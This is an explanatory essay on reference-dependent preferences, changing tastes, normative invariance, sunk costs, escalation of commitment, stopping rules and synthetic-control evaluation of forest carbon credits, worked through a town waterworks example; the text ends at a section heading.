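*A Model of Reference-Dependent Preferences* (Kőszegi and Rabin, 2006) proposed that a person's reference point is whatever she recently expected. Economists had long assumed it was the status quo. On Kőszegi and Rabin's account, an employee who expected a salary of $60,000 and gets $50,000 feels a loss, even if she earned less the year before. Most experiments couldn't separate expectations from the status quo, because people who receive a mug in a laboratory usually expect to keep it. Some of what looks like status quo bias may therefore be attachment to what people expected.

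In the model, a person cares about what she gets and about how it compares with what she expected. If c is what she gets and r is what she expected, then

value = m(c) + sum over k of μ( mₖ(cₖ) − mₖ(rₖ) )

Here m is ordinary value, and k runs over the kinds of thing she cares about, such as goods and money. The function μ assigns a feeling to a difference of x, equal to ηx for a gain and ηλx for a loss. The weight η measures how much these feelings matter to her, and λ measures her loss aversion.

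Suppose a resident can buy a water filter worth 100 to her, with η at 1 and λ at 2. If she expects to buy it at a price p, buying brings no surprise. Not buying saves her p, which feels like a gain, but costs her a filter she was counting on:

buying: 100 − p

not buying: p − 2 × 100

So she buys at any price up to 150. If she didn't expect to buy, the filter feels like a gain and the payment like a loss:

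buying: (100 − p) + 100 − 2p = 200 − 3p

not buying: 0

Now she buys only up to about 67. At a price of 120, the values are

| | She buys | She doesn't buy |
|---|---|---|
| She expected to buy | −20 | −80 |
| She expected not to buy | −160 | 0 |

A *personal equilibrium* is a plan that a person would carry out if she expected to. Here both plans qualify, so she will do whichever she expects to do. But she can compare the plans in advance, each under its own expectation, and not buying is better, with a value of 0 rather than −20. Kőszegi and Rabin call the best such plan the *preferred* personal equilibrium. When she knows the price, this plan always agrees with ordinary value, so she should plan to buy below 100 and not above. Loss aversion can hurt her only if she forms the wrong expectation. Car dealers sometimes exploit this by promising a very low price, then raising it once the customer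 is used to the idea of owning the car.

Uncertainty makes it harder for her to avoid the effect of her expectations. Suppose the filter will be free with probability q and otherwise far too expensive, and the shop unexpectedly offers it at a price in between. She will pay up to (200 + 100q)/3, which is about 67 if a free filter was very unlikely and 83 if it was an even chance, because the hope of getting one has made her more attached to it. A low expected price can also make her less willing to pay a higher one. She would pay up to 120 if she was sure she would buy at 60, but only up to 110 if she was sure she would buy at 30, because the extra payment would feel like a larger loss.

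She can even be worse off for having the chance to buy. Let the price be 0 or 50 with equal probability. Her only self-consistent plan is to buy at either price, because once she knows she would take a free filter, going without one feels like a loss. Before she learns the price, this plan is worth

75 − 12.5 × (λ − 1)

With λ at 2, the plan is worth 62.5. If λ were above 7, its value would be negative, and she would be better off if no shop sold filters. Likewise, a council that announces a project it may not finish exposes residents to a disappointment they would otherwise have avoided.

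### Testing the model

The experimental evidence for this model is mixed. In *Expectations as Endowments*, Marzilli Ericson and Fuster (2011) gave people an item and varied the chance that they would be allowed to trade it for another. If expectations set the reference point, people who probably can't trade should grow more attached to what they have. In the experiment, these people did choose to keep their item more often. In the same year, Abeler and colleagues reported support for the model from an experiment on how hard people work.

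Heffetz and List got a different result in *Is the Endowment Effect a Reference Effect?* They treated a mug and a pen alike except for the probability that the participant would end up owning each. Expectations alone produced none of the usual preference for the item one already has.

Camerer, Dreber and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluating replicability of laboratory experiments in Economics*, then repeated 18 published experiments, using samples with at least a 90% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original. They found a significant effect in the original direction in 11. Ericson and Fuster's was among the failures. Abeler's result replicated only weakly, according to Heffetz (2018), in *Are Reference Points Merely Lagged Beliefs Over Probabilities?*

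Heffetz suspected that people can know a probability without having got used to it. Participants in these experiments often have only a few minutes between learning the odds and choosing, so he let his own participants watch repeated demonstrations of the odds so that the expectation could "sink in". Behaviour moved towards the model's predictions in two experiments on exchanging items, with 480 people in all, but not in two experiments on effort, with 127 and 120 people.

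Another explanation is that people differ in how they feel about losses. Goette, Graeber and colleagues (2020), in *Heterogeneity of Gain-Loss Attitudes and Expectations-Based Reference Points*, gave 1,024 people an item and asked whether they wanted to exchange it. Some knew there was a 50% chance that the researchers would force an exchange whatever they chose. This gives a loss-averse person a reason to agree to the exchange, because if she tries to keep the item, she might still lose it. A *gain-seeking* person, who enjoys a gain more than she minds an equal loss, has a reason to refuse.

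On average, the threat of a forced exchange made almost no difference. Without it, 38% of participants chose to exchange, and with it the share was 0.4 percentage points lower. But the researchers had already classified the participants by how they rated two other items, and the groups moved in opposite directions, as the model predicts. These opposite effects partly cancel out, and Goette and colleagues calculated that an experiment would need about 2,250 people to detect the small average effect that remains.

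*De Gustibus and Disputes about Reference Dependence* (Campos-Mercade, Goette and colleagues, 2026) includes an experiment in which 500 students chose how many rows of blurry Greek text to transcribe. Students had a 50% chance of earning $0.20 a row and a 50% chance of getting a fixed sum however much they did. The fixed sum was most likely $20 in one condition and most likely nothing in the other. The reward for work was the same in both, so someone with a fixed reference point should do the same amount. Students chose about 26% more rows when the fixed sum was most likely $20. The increase was larger among the more loss-averse students, whom the researchers had identified by how much an uncertain wage put them off working.

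This is the best evidence so far that expectations matter, and the researchers registered their predictions in advance. But it does not fully support the model. In the transcription experiment, the correlation between a student's measured loss aversion and her response was only 0.18. Gain-seeking people, about a quarter of the participants, responded in the predicted direction in only one of the two experiments. Campos-Mercade and colleagues accept that other factors, including the status quo, may affect behaviour. Ericson and Fuster (2013) had likewise suggested in *The Endowment Effect* that a theory may need several reference points. The council can expect a broken promise to disappoint residents, but it cannot reliably calculate how much.

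### Which preferences should judge the plan?

When only expectations change, the resident in the shop can compare −20 with 0 because the same tastes lie behind both figures. Suppose instead that the new works would change the residents' tastes. To keep the problem simple, treat them as one person, and consider a year of service after building is over:

| | Value of the old works | Value of the new works |
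|---|---|---|
| Judged by people used to the old works | 100 | 130 |
| Judged by people used to the new works | 120 | 90 |

Residents want the higher pressure that the new works would bring. Once they had it, they would take it for granted and miss the taste of the old water. They now prefer the new works by 30, but would prefer the old works by 30 after the change.

Decision theory usually goes by the chooser's present preferences, which is appealing because these are the only preferences the chooser has. But this rule gives no direct weight to the preferences the chooser will have when living with the result. A twenty-year-old who cares nothing for comfort in old age could follow it and save nothing. Past preferences seem to have even less authority. Few people think a woman of fifty should join a circus because she longed to at seven, although many would respect the written wishes of someone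 who now has dementia.

In *Prudence for Changing Selves* (2006), the philosopher Krister Bykvist considers someone who would prefer being single if he married and being married if he stayed single. Bykvist argues that you should judge each life by the preferences you would have while leading it and ignore those you would have if you never led it. On this view, the town's residents should compare 100 with 90, ignore the other two figures, and keep the old works.

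One objection is that contentment can be manufactured. If a campaign made residents love the old water enough to value it at 150, Bykvist's rule would favour the campaign over any new pump. That may be acceptable for a harmless change of taste, but less so if the change comes from a drug or years of propaganda. Bykvist could count only preferences that people form in an acceptable way, but he would then need a standard of acceptability that doesn't come from the preferences themselves.

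Richard Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), treats the problem as one of combining the preferences of several people, who are your past, present and future selves. You take a weighted average of how much each of them values an outcome. If the residents give their present selves a weight of w and their later selves the rest, and leave out the past, then

new works: 130w + 90 × (1 − w) = 90 + 40w

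old works: 100

The old works stays at 100 because tastes don't change if nobody builds. The residents should therefore build if w is above one quarter. Pettigrew's approach explains why both sides of the argument have some force, but here the decision depends entirely on w. He leaves people considerable freedom in setting it, so someone who already wants the new works can choose a weight that supports building it. Both his answer and Bykvist's also assume that one self's 90 equals another's.

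### Choosing what you can't imagine

The table assumes that residents know what they would think of the new water. L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that we can't know this about the outcomes of some of our most important choices. An experience can teach you something you couldn't have learned any other way, and it can change what you care about. Her imaginary example is becoming a vampire. Your friends who have done it say they love it, but you can't tell what it is like until you are one, and by then you will have a vampire's values. She thinks having a first child can be similar. If you can't value an outcome by imagining it, you can't choose by weighing the values of the outcomes. Paul suggests deciding instead whether you want to discover who you would become.

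Critics, Pettigrew among them, reply that not knowing how much you will value something is just another kind of uncertainty. Suppose that of ten people like you who made the change, seven value their new life at 130 and three at 60. The average is

0.7 × 130 + 0.3 × 60 = 109

and you can compare that with the 100 you have now. Paul objects that someone who settles such a personal question from other people's reports gives up making the choice from her own point of view. This seems a real cost when a couple are deciding whether to have children. It matters much less to a council, which ought to consult other people anyway and could send a few residents to spend a month in a town with new pumps.

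The vampire case poses a harder problem for the critics than missing information does. Vampires may accurately report how they feel and still approve of the change because it altered their minds. More surveys wouldn't settle whether their approval should count, because that depends on which preferences to use, the choice Bykvist and Pettigrew tried to make.

### Normative invariance

Suppose the council had a rule to do whatever residents' *actual* later preferences favour. Either choice would then be wrong under the rule. If the council built, residents would come to prefer the old works by 120 to 90, so it should not have built. If it didn't build, they would go on preferring the new works by 130 to 100, so it should have built.

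The rule violates *normative invariance*, the principle that whether you ought to do something doesn't depend on whether you do it. The philosopher H. A. Prichard defended an early version in 1932. More exactly, for any option A,

you ought to do A if and only if, were you to do A, it would still be true that you ought to do A

The principle resembles the complaint against causal decision theory that its advice can change with your expectations about yourself, as it does in self-frustrating decisions. But the principle concerns what you actually do, whatever you expected. Bykvist's own answer satisfies the principle in the town's case, because the comparison is between 100 and 90 whether or not the council builds.

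It is less clear that violating the principle makes a rule wrong. Bykvist (2007), in *Violations of normative invariance*, argues that it is not in itself paradoxical for an act's rightness or wrongness to depend on whether someone performs it. If so, the rule about actual later preferences may be a coherent way to judge choices, but it is still useless for making them, because no option lets the council follow it.

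Even ordinary consequentialism, the view that you ought to do whatever would have the best results, seems to violate the principle. What you do may change which options you have and what would have followed from the options you didn't take. Roth (2026) attributes this objection to Erik Carlson, Bykvist and Johan Gustafsson in *You should believe and desire what would be best*, the handout for a talk at the University of Toronto.

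Roth illustrates the second possibility with a bet on a fair coin, which someone will toss only if you accept. You accept and lose. In hindsight, it seems clear that you should have refused. Normative invariance implies that if you *had* refused, it would still have been true that you should have refused. But then nobody would have tossed the coin, and it seems there would have been only an even chance that you would have lost by accepting.

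Roth replies that the chance is 100%. He imagines a friend who could have vetoed your bet. If you lose, we can truly say that the friend could have prevented your loss. That is certain only if it is also certain that, had he vetoed the bet, you would have lost by making it. Yet after a veto nobody would have tossed the coin either. Roth concludes that the results of an option stay the same when we imagine you taking a different one. If your list of options stays the same too, the best option can't depend on which one you take, and consequentialism satisfies the principle.

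Roth's clever veto example may not show as much as he wants. When we say the friend could have prevented the loss, we already know how the coin landed. If he had vetoed the bet, we would say only that he might have saved you some money. Roth also acknowledges that existing theories of "if" sentences don't predict the equivalence he needs. He says he argues for it in other work, so the handout alone doesn't establish it.

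None of this affects advice given before the toss. The coin's odds are the same whether or not you bet, so whether you should bet given those odds doesn't depend on your actual choice.

### The monk who shouldn't want what is good for him

Roth is mainly interested in what people should believe and desire. He holds that you should desire what it would be best to desire, which can differ from what is good. Suppose a Buddhist monk is close to Nirvana and has one desire left, which is to eat. If he lost that desire, he would reach Nirvana. But if he *wanted* to lose it and then did, he would starve and have to begin his journey again, with a great many desires.

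As things stand, it would be good for the monk to stop desiring food. If people should desire what is actually good, as one view holds, he should want to stop. But if he did want to, stopping would be bad for him, so he shouldn't want to. That violates normative invariance for desires. Roth avoids the problem by assessing the desire as it would be if the monk had it. It would be a desire for something bad, so he shouldn't have it.

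The monk could get exactly what he wanted and be worse off, because wanting it would have changed its consequences. This differs from the familiar case of an insomniac who can't sleep because he wants to so badly. The insomniac's desire keeps him awake, but sleep would be just as good for him if he got it.

An obvious objection to Roth's view is that it would let people bribe us into absurd desires. Suppose someone shows you a box full of mud and promises that if you desire the mud, he will put good presents in all the even-numbered boxes, so that you will know which other boxes to want. Desiring the mud would then lead to many sensible desires. Roth answers that causing other good desires does not make a desire better in the sense that interests him. You may have a practical reason to make yourself want the mud, but it is still a bad thing to want. In the monk's case, by contrast, the desire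 changes the value of the thing desired.

Roth's answer depends on separating these two kinds of effect, and the monk faces both. If he wanted to lose his appetite, that desire would block his way to Nirvana, which is a practical reason against having it, like the one in the bribe. The desire would also make losing his appetite bad. An observer could still reasonably hope that the monk stops wanting food, since the observer's hope wouldn't make him starve. Some philosophers define the good as whatever it is fitting to desire, and they could appeal to that observer to explain why losing the appetite is good for the monk. Roth points out that they would then have to say which observers count, and would find it harder to explain why what is good for the monk should motivate *him*.

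## Comparing again while the plan is under way

Suppose the residents' tastes stay as they were, and the council votes to build even though overhauling the old works would have been better by 40. Two years later, a new councillor finds the original figures and proposes stopping. She is right that the council made a mistake, but stopping now would be a larger mistake than the decision to build.

Ten of the twelve years remain. If the council continues, residents get two more years of service at 60 and then eight at 130:

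2 × 60 + 8 × 130 = 1,160

Nobody has maintained the old works since the council announced its replacement, so it would now give only 80 a year, or 800 in total. Continuing is therefore better by 360.

The comparison has shifted by 400, from −40 to +360, although the council has learned nothing more about the new works. Of this shift, 100 is a loss that residents have already had and that stopping can't recover, because they spent two years at 60 a year when an overhaul would have given them 110. The other 300 is damage to the fallback. If the council had maintained the old works, it could still overhaul them and get 110 a year, or 1,100 over ten years, but neglect has reduced that total by 300.

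lead now = lead at the start + interim cost already paid + damage to the fallback

360 = −40 + 100 + 300

If the council had maintained the old works, only the 100 would have arisen, and continuing would lead by 60. Each year of building adds 50 to the plan's lead over a maintained fallback, so continuing would still have become the right choice by the end of the first year, when the plan would have been ahead by 10.

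The town got half a building for the 100, but only some savings on upkeep for the other 300. That 300 favours continuing only because it makes stopping worse. Continuing's lead of 360 over stopping also doesn't show that the council was right to start. The twelve-year total will be 1,280 if the council finishes, still 40 less than the overhaul's, and 920 if it stops.

### Sunk costs

A *sunk cost* is one that the actor can't recover whatever it does next. Treating it as a reason to continue is the *sunk cost fallacy*. A councillor who argues that the town must finish because it has put up with two years of bad water commits the fallacy, even though her conclusion is correct. One way to catch the mistake is to imagine a different past with the same future. If service had been worth 20 in each of those two years instead of 60, the town would have lost another 80, but continuing would still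 be better by 360.

The fallacy does harm when the two arguments lead to different conclusions. Suppose the council has maintained the old works, but the contractor now needs four more years instead of two. Continuing would give 4 × 60 + 6 × 130 = 1,020 and an overhaul would give 1,100, so the council should stop, however much the first two years cost.

*The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (Arkes and Blumer, 1985) quotes an American senator who said in 1981 that ending a waterway project after spending $1.1 billion would be an unconscionable mishandling of taxpayers' money. It also quotes a nuclear industry executive who wanted to get plants under construction before protesters noticed, because nobody would stop them after that. The paper calls this reasoning irrational, and it is if it rests only on the money already spent. But a half-built plant costs less to finish than a new one costs to build,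 so a government that would never have approved the plant might be right to complete it. The executive's trick could therefore work even on people who ignore sunk costs.

Some philosophers think past costs can matter. Marginal Revolution's *When is it rational to honor sunk costs?* (2004) reports an argument by Thomas Kelly that people may reasonably want others' sacrifices not to have been in vain. If the town's residents feel this way, finishing the works has an extra benefit, which the council should count at whatever it is worth to them. A benefit of 20 wouldn't be enough to justify finishing a plan that is 80 behind. The Prindle Institute (2022) adds that someone who knows she honours sunk costs can use the habit to commit herself to something, for example by buying a concert ticket on Friday so that she will go on Saturday. The drawback is that she will also go if she wakes up ill.

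### Evidence that people escalate

Arkes and Blumer asked 61 students to imagine having bought a $100 ski trip and a $50 one, then finding that both were for the same weekend. In the scenario, they expected to enjoy the $50 trip more and couldn't return either ticket, yet 33 chose the $100 trip.

In another question, students imagined running a company that was developing a plane invisible to radar. The project was 90% complete when a rival began selling a faster and more economical one. Of 48 students, 41 would spend the last 10% of the funds. When the company hadn't yet started, only 10 of 60 would spend $1 million on such a plane, and the result was the same at $10 million. The fallacy isn't the only reason for this gap, because students in the first group could get a complete $10 million plane for about $1 million more, an option the other groups didn't have. Still, the rival's plane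 was so much better that even the last million looks like a poor investment.

Arkes and Blumer also ran an experiment at a university theatre, where they randomly gave some buyers of $15 season tickets a discount. In the first half of the season, the 18 people who paid full price used 4.11 tickets on average, compared with 3.32 for the 19 who got $2 off and 3.29 for the 17 who got $7 off. These differences were statistically significant only in one-sided tests. In the second half, the groups did not differ significantly.

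*Escalation of commitment* is the tendency to put more into a failing course of action, especially one that you chose yourself. *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (Staw, 1976) describes the original experiment, in which 240 business students played an executive. Some chose which of two product lines would receive $10 million, and others read that someone else had chosen. They then learned how the chosen line had performed and divided another $20 million between the two. Students gave a failing line far more if they had chosen it themselves.

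Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, repeated Staw's experiment with 365 Polish speakers and found no sign of escalation. Participants gave more to successful lines, whoever had made the first choice. The test of whether responsibility mattered more after failure than after success gave p = 0.704. Staw had asked the students who chose for themselves to justify their choice in writing, and the replication left this out. This may matter, because if people escalate to defend a decision, they may do it more after arguing for it.

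Other attempts to replicate Staw's result have had mixed outcomes. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) reports partial support, and FORRT's online atlas of replications lists a 2022 attempt as mixed, under *Knee-deep in the big muddy*. The wider evidence on sunk costs is also mixed. In *Revisiting the psychology of waste*, Zhu and Feldman (2025) repeated three studies of people's wish to avoid seeming wasteful, and two replicated. Białek and colleagues cite an experiment by Negrini, Riedl and Wibral in which the same people honoured sunk costs in imaginary stories but did the opposite in a behavioural task.

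The council should guard against escalation, but it shouldn't assume that every decision to continue is escalation. It also can't rely on new members to be immune. Olivola (2018) ran eight experiments with 6,076 participants, varying whether the person deciding or somebody else had incurred the sunk cost, and found that other people's sunk costs also influenced decisions. For example, people were more likely to keep eating a bland cake when someone else had spent time and money baking it.

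### One more step

A council can ignore sunk costs and still end up with an outcome it would never have agreed to. Suppose the old works gives 80 a year, and every year the contractor says the new one needs just two more years.

| Years already spent building | Continuing, if two years remain | Stopping | Lead of continuing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,160 | 800 | +360 |
| 5 | 770 | 560 | +210 |
| 9 | 250 | 240 | +10 |
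| 10 | 120 | 160 | −40 |

Each year until the tenth, the council compares the remaining years correctly and carries on. It then stops, with a twelve-year total of 10 × 60 + 2 × 80 = 760. That is less than the 920 it would have had by stopping after two years, and less than the 870 the engineers expected from continuing to patch the old works. The council's mistake was to keep believing the contractor's latest estimate, when by year 5 his record was a better guide.

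Accurate forecasts don't remove the problem entirely. Warren Quinn's *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (1990) describes a person who wears a device that gives her a constant electric shock. The device has 1,001 settings, from 0 to 1,000, according to *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2011), a post on the blog Philosophy, et cetera. She can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings, but the high ones are excruciating. In the version in Tenenbaum and Raffman's *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, she gets $100,000 each time she moves up one setting, and she can never move down. Each step seems worth taking because it brings a lot of money and no extra pain that she can notice. But at the top, she would gladly return all the money, and pay more, to go back to zero.

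Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy reply that the steps do hurt. Suppose she tries the settings in random order and describes each one many times. Somewhere she must call one setting "moderately painful" slightly more often than the one below it, perhaps 4% of the time instead of 3.7%. She should treat that as evidence of more pain and charge it against the money. To see how this would work, let each payment be worth 1 to her and let the total pain at setting n cost n²/200:

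value of stopping at setting n = n − n²/200

The next step stops being worthwhile at setting 100, where she is 50 ahead. At 200 she has lost everything she gained, and at 1,000 she is 4,000 behind. Someone who rounds each step's pain down to nothing will continue to the last setting. *Do we have Vague Projects?* (Philosophy, et cetera, 2016) similarly holds that our interest in avoiding pain comes in degrees.

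Tenenbaum and Raffman object that she may care only about how she feels now, not about how she would describe it on other occasions. They also consider a smoker for whom each cigarette carries the same tiny, independent chance of causing cancer. If one cigarette is worth its risk, so is the next, so the standard theory seems to make it rational for him only to smoke always or never. But many people would think it sensible to smoke a few and then quit.

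Their own solution starts from projects with no exact point of completion. Someone writing a book has to work on many afternoons, but no single afternoon is necessary. She can therefore fail to finish even though no single choice was irrational. Likewise, the self-torturer has two vague projects, to make enough money and to live relatively free of pain. She is rational if she stops at any point where she has achieved both acceptably. On the same view, she may take the money if someone offers her only one step.

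Elson, in *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, argues that this doesn't justify revising the standard theory, because most vague projects only raise the old paradox about how many grains make a heap. Portmore, in *What's a rational self-torturer to do?*, grants that each step satisfies the self-torturer's preferences better than staying where she is, but denies that she should always take it.

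Unlike the self-torturer, the council can measure how much it loses at each step. A year's delay reduces the plan's value by 70, so a month's delay reduces it by about 6. That is too little to justify cancelling a waterworks, but fourteen such months would use up the plan's whole gain of 80 over a steady service. If the council keeps a running total of these losses, it doesn't need to resolve the philosophical puzzle.

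### Keeping a way back

The council should keep the forecasts it published before the first vote, including those for the options it rejected. Without this record, the council will have only a decaying works to compare the plan with two years later, and the plan will appear to have been a good idea. Keeping the record takes little staff time, though officials who expect it to embarrass them may write vaguer forecasts.

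The council can then keep two sets of accounts, one for whether it was right to start and one for whether it is right to continue:

| | New works | Alternative | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting, over twelve years | 1,280 | 1,320 | −40 |
| Continuing, over the last ten | 1,160 | 800 | +360 |
| Continuing, had the council maintained the old works | 1,160 | 1,100 | +60 |

The council should publish the lines together, because opponents will quote the first as a reason to stop and supporters will quote the second as proof that they were right. The third line shows how much of the case for continuing comes from neglect.

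Maintaining the fallback costs money, and its value depends on how likely the council is to need it. Suppose there is a 25% chance that, after two years, the contractor will need four more. The council would then stop and get 1,100 if it had maintained the works, or continue and get 1,020 if it had neglected them. Before the council starts, maintenance is therefore worth 0.25 × 80 = 20, or 10 for each of the two years. It also cuts the maximum extra payments that the contractor could extract, from 360 to 60. Having a real alternative may also reduce escalation. In a laboratory experiment with 100 business students, McCain (1986) found that people put less into a failing investment when they had other investments available.

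The council can adopt a stopping rule by deciding in advance what would make it give up. If k years of building remain at the two-year review, continuing is worth 1,300 − 70k, which is less than the overhaul's 1,100 when k is more than about 2.9. So the council could resolve to stop if the engineers expect building to take longer than that from the review.

Such a rule can also end a good project. In experiments with innovation managers, Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester distinguish persisting with a failing project from abandoning a promising one too early. A strict rule makes the first error less likely but the second more likely. Suppose the true delay is either two years or four. Stopping loses 60 if the delay is two years, and continuing loses 80 if it is four. The council should stop only if it thinks the longer delay has at least a 43% chance (60/140), so one alarming report may not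 be enough.

Someone also has to apply the rule. *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions* (Dunegan, Barton and Duchon) found conditional support, in a working organisation, for giving later decisions to someone other than the person who made the first one. However, the newcomer knows less about the project. *Deescalation Strategies* (Simonson and Staw, 1992) compared several techniques and found that making bad outcomes less threatening to the decision maker was among the most effective. A council that wants honest reviews should therefore not sack an engineer for reporting a delay.

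### When to break a stopping rule

Michael Bratman thinks the self-torturer should choose a stopping point at the outset and keep to it. If she plans to stop at setting 25 and then goes past it, she can expect to continue to the end and regret it. Duncan MacIntosh thinks she should pick the point at random from a safe range. Tenenbaum and Raffman ask what is wrong with stopping at 26 instead, if 26 is also acceptable and she prefers it. They see no reason why a rational person who passes 25 must go on to the end. White (2017) finds both the planning approach and theirs incomplete.

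Their objection is fair if she will stop at 26, but that is a prediction about her own behavior. On the figures above, the extra step is worth about 0.75, and sliding to the top would leave her about 4,000 worse off. She should take the step only if the chance of sliding is below roughly 1 in 5,400. She could use the excuse that she used to go past 25 just as easily at 26, so she needs a specific reason to think she will resist it there.

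The council should break its rule when an assumption behind it has turned out to be false and an outsider can confirm this. Suppose the review finds that four years of building remain, so the rule requires stopping, but also that the old works has decayed to 80 a year. Continuing is now worth 1,020 and stopping only 800. With the old works at 80 a year, the limit should have been about 7.1 years instead of 2.9. A resolute planner might still stop because she had resolved to, and the town would lose 220.

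Officials who want to escape the rule could bring this about by neglecting the pumps, so the council should give their upkeep to a department with no stake in the new works. The council should not break the rule because of the money already spent, or because another year seems a small delay, since it adopted the rule to resist those arguments. If it extends the deadline for a good reason, it should set the new one before the old one passes. A council that has already extended its deadline twice should expect to want a third extension and should ask for much better evidence before granting it.

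## Judging the result afterwards

Suppose the council finishes the new waterworks on schedule, and in year 10 the mayor wants to tell voters what the project achieved. The council can measure the present service of 130 a year, but not what the old works would be providing by now, because it is gone. The improvement is 30 if the old works would have held steady at 100, and 75 if it would have fallen to 55, as the engineers forecast.

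The council can estimate the missing figure from towns that kept their old works. A plain average of those towns is a poor guide if they were different to begin with. A *synthetic control* is a weighted average of comparison cases, in which the analyst picks the weights so that the average matches the case of interest in the years *before* the intervention. Suppose that the town's service had slipped from 104 to 100 before the vote, while Ashby's stayed at 120 and Barton's fell from 96 to 90. One third of Ashby and two thirds of Barton reproduce the town's record:

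⅓ × 120 + ⅔ × 96 = 104

⅓ × 120 + ⅔ × 90 = 100

By year 10, Ashby is at 105 and Barton at 60. The synthetic town is therefore at 75, and the estimated gain from the new works is 55. In general, if Yₜ is the town's result in year t, Yⱼₜ is the result in comparison town j and wⱼ is that town's weight,

estimated effect in year t = Yₜ − sum over j of wⱼ × Yⱼₜ

where no weight is negative and the weights add up to 1. The advantage over the engineers' forecast is that a drought in year 6 would hit Ashby and Barton too, so the baseline would move with events that nobody foresaw.

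Analysts usually check a synthetic control in two ways. They can choose the weights without using the last few years before the intervention, then see whether the weighted average still follows the real case through those years. They can also run a *placebo test*, in which they treat each comparison town as if it had built a new works and calculate its gap. With 20 comparison towns, the real gap would be the largest by chance about once in 21 times. Even a control that passes both checks may have matched by luck, especially if the analyst had hundreds of places to choose from and only a few years to match.

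The method also assumes that the project did not affect the comparison towns. Suppose the new works hired away Barton's best engineers, so that Barton fell to 48 instead of 60. The synthetic town would then be at 67 and the estimated gain would be 63. The extra 8 is damage to Barton, wrongly counted as a benefit of the project. If the town had instead sold spare water to Barton and raised its service to 75, the estimate would drop to 45, even though the project had helped both towns. More distant comparison towns would avoid these *spillovers*, but they would probably resemble the town less. The same trade-off recurs throughout the dispute over forest carbon credits.

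### Forest carbon credits

In a voluntary REDD+ (reducing emissions from deforestation and forest degradation) project, a developer protects an area of tropical forest and sells a credit for each tonne of carbon dioxide it claims to have kept out of the air. The number of credits depends on how much forest would have disappeared without the project. Developers forecast this, often by extrapolating past deforestation, and the forecast typically stays fixed for ten years.

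West, Wunder and colleagues (2023), in *Action needed to make carbon offsets from tropical forest conservation work*, compared such forecasts with synthetic controls. They began with 27 projects in Peru, Colombia, Cambodia, the Democratic Republic of Congo, Tanzania and Zambia, and kept the 26 sites that had a good match. Six of the 26 showed some evidence of less deforestation than their controls. In Peru, where the projects did best, developers had forecast an average loss of 3,661 hectares a year without protection. The study's main estimate of the actual reduction was 686 hectares a year, and a different set of controls gave 1,269.

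Eighteen projects had published enough data for a comparison of credits. Their developers had expected to generate 89 million credits by 2020. The University of Cambridge's *Millions of carbon credits are generated by overestimating forest preservation*, which gives the figures from the final version of the study in *Science*, reports that only 5.4 million of these, or 6%, matched real reductions. Buyers had already used 14.6 million credits from the projects to offset their own emissions.

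Verra, which certified the projects, replied to the first version of the study. It objected that the controls left out forest type, farming practices and access to markets, and that each contained only one to six areas. It also argued that the controls probably faced little threat, whereas developers choose forests that are in danger. If that is right, the controls understate how much forest the project areas would have lost without the projects.

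Mitchard, Carstairs and colleagues (2023), in *Serious errors impair an assessment of forest carbon projects*, made the criticism more specific. One of them sat on an advisory group at Verra. For one Congolese project in dense rainforest, three of the four control areas were in savanna woodland. The project existed to stop a logging concession from becoming active, but none of its controls was in a concession. West and his colleagues had accepted a control if, at the end of the trial years, its deforestation differed from the project's by no more than 0.5% of the project's area. That test is loose for sites that had lost less than 0.5% of their forest altogether. Mitchard and colleagues applied two stricter tests, and 24 of 30 sites failed at least one. When they removed a single filter from the method, the result changed direction at seven sites. One Colombian project went from 7,000 hectares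 less deforestation than its control to 2,500 hectares more.

They also objected to the satellite data. Suppose the satellite detects a share R_d of real deforestation and wrongly reports deforestation in a share R_f of intact forest, at the same rates in the project and the control. Then

measured difference = true difference × (R_d − R_f)

A project that saved 1,000 hectares would appear to have saved 828 hectares using the data makers' figures for wet tropical forest (0.83 and 0.002), but only 110 using figures from a study of drier African countries (0.19 and 0.08).

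These problems seriously weaken the verdict on any single project, and the Congolese match looks indefensible. They weaken the verdict on the credits as a whole less. Mitchard and colleagues also found two arithmetic errors, one of which was using the 89 million credits that developers expected instead of the 65 million they had issued. By their calculation, correcting both raises the share of real credits from 6.1% to 9.8%. In *Tropical forest carbon offsets deliver partial gains amid persistent over-crediting* (2025), a separate team, Tang, Yang and colleagues, built synthetic controls for 52 projects in 12 countries. They could confirm 13.2% of the reported credits, according to the science magazine Eos.

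*Learning lessons from over-crediting to ensure additionality in forest carbon credits* (Swinfield, Williams and colleagues, 2026) is the best test of the objections so far. It combined six evaluations of 44 projects. Two of the evaluations were by West, who is also a co-author of this paper. Deforestation was lower than in the controls at 36 of the 44 projects, though the difference was statistically significant at only 12. A project without a significant effect may therefore still have done some good, and "most projects failed" was too harsh a reading of the earlier study. But the projects together claimed 10.7 times as much avoided deforestation as the evaluations supported (95% confidence interval 5.4 to 26.5). A few very large projects account for much of this, and without the nine biggest issuers of credits the ratio is about 4.

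Swinfield and colleagues also checked whether public satellite data omit deforestation that appears on the developers' own maps. Inside the projects, the public data showed more deforestation, with a median of 0.26% a year compared with 0.17% on the developers' maps. Mitchard and colleagues had criticised a different data set, so this result doesn't show that West's choice of data was sound, but it does show that the excess credits don't result from that choice.

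Verra's argument about hidden threats is harder to test, because nobody can measure a factor that nobody recorded. In *Unobserved confounders cannot explain over-crediting in avoided deforestation carbon projects*, Guizar-Coutiño, Nicholson and colleagues (2026) asked how strong such a factor would have to be to explain the excess claims. The approach goes back to the argument over smoking, when the statistician R. A. Fisher suggested that a gene might cause both smoking and lung cancer. Jerome Cornfield and others answered that the gene would have to be nine times as common among smokers to explain their ninefold risk. For the forests, the strongest recorded factor was travel time to the nearest town. Of 23 projects with usable claims, five had claimed no more than the evaluation supported. A hidden factor as strong as travel time would explain the excess claims of five more, and one three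 times as strong would still leave six projects' excess claims unexplained. Some projects may well have faced local threats that the data miss, but it is hard to believe that most faced threats so large.

Spillovers probably don't help the developers' case either. If protecting one forest sends loggers into another that serves as a control, the control loses more trees and the project looks more effective than it was. *A global evaluation of the effectiveness of voluntary REDD+ projects* (2022) found no substantial displacement within 10 kilometres of project boundaries, but timber markets can shift logging much further away.

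### Plants that made more waste

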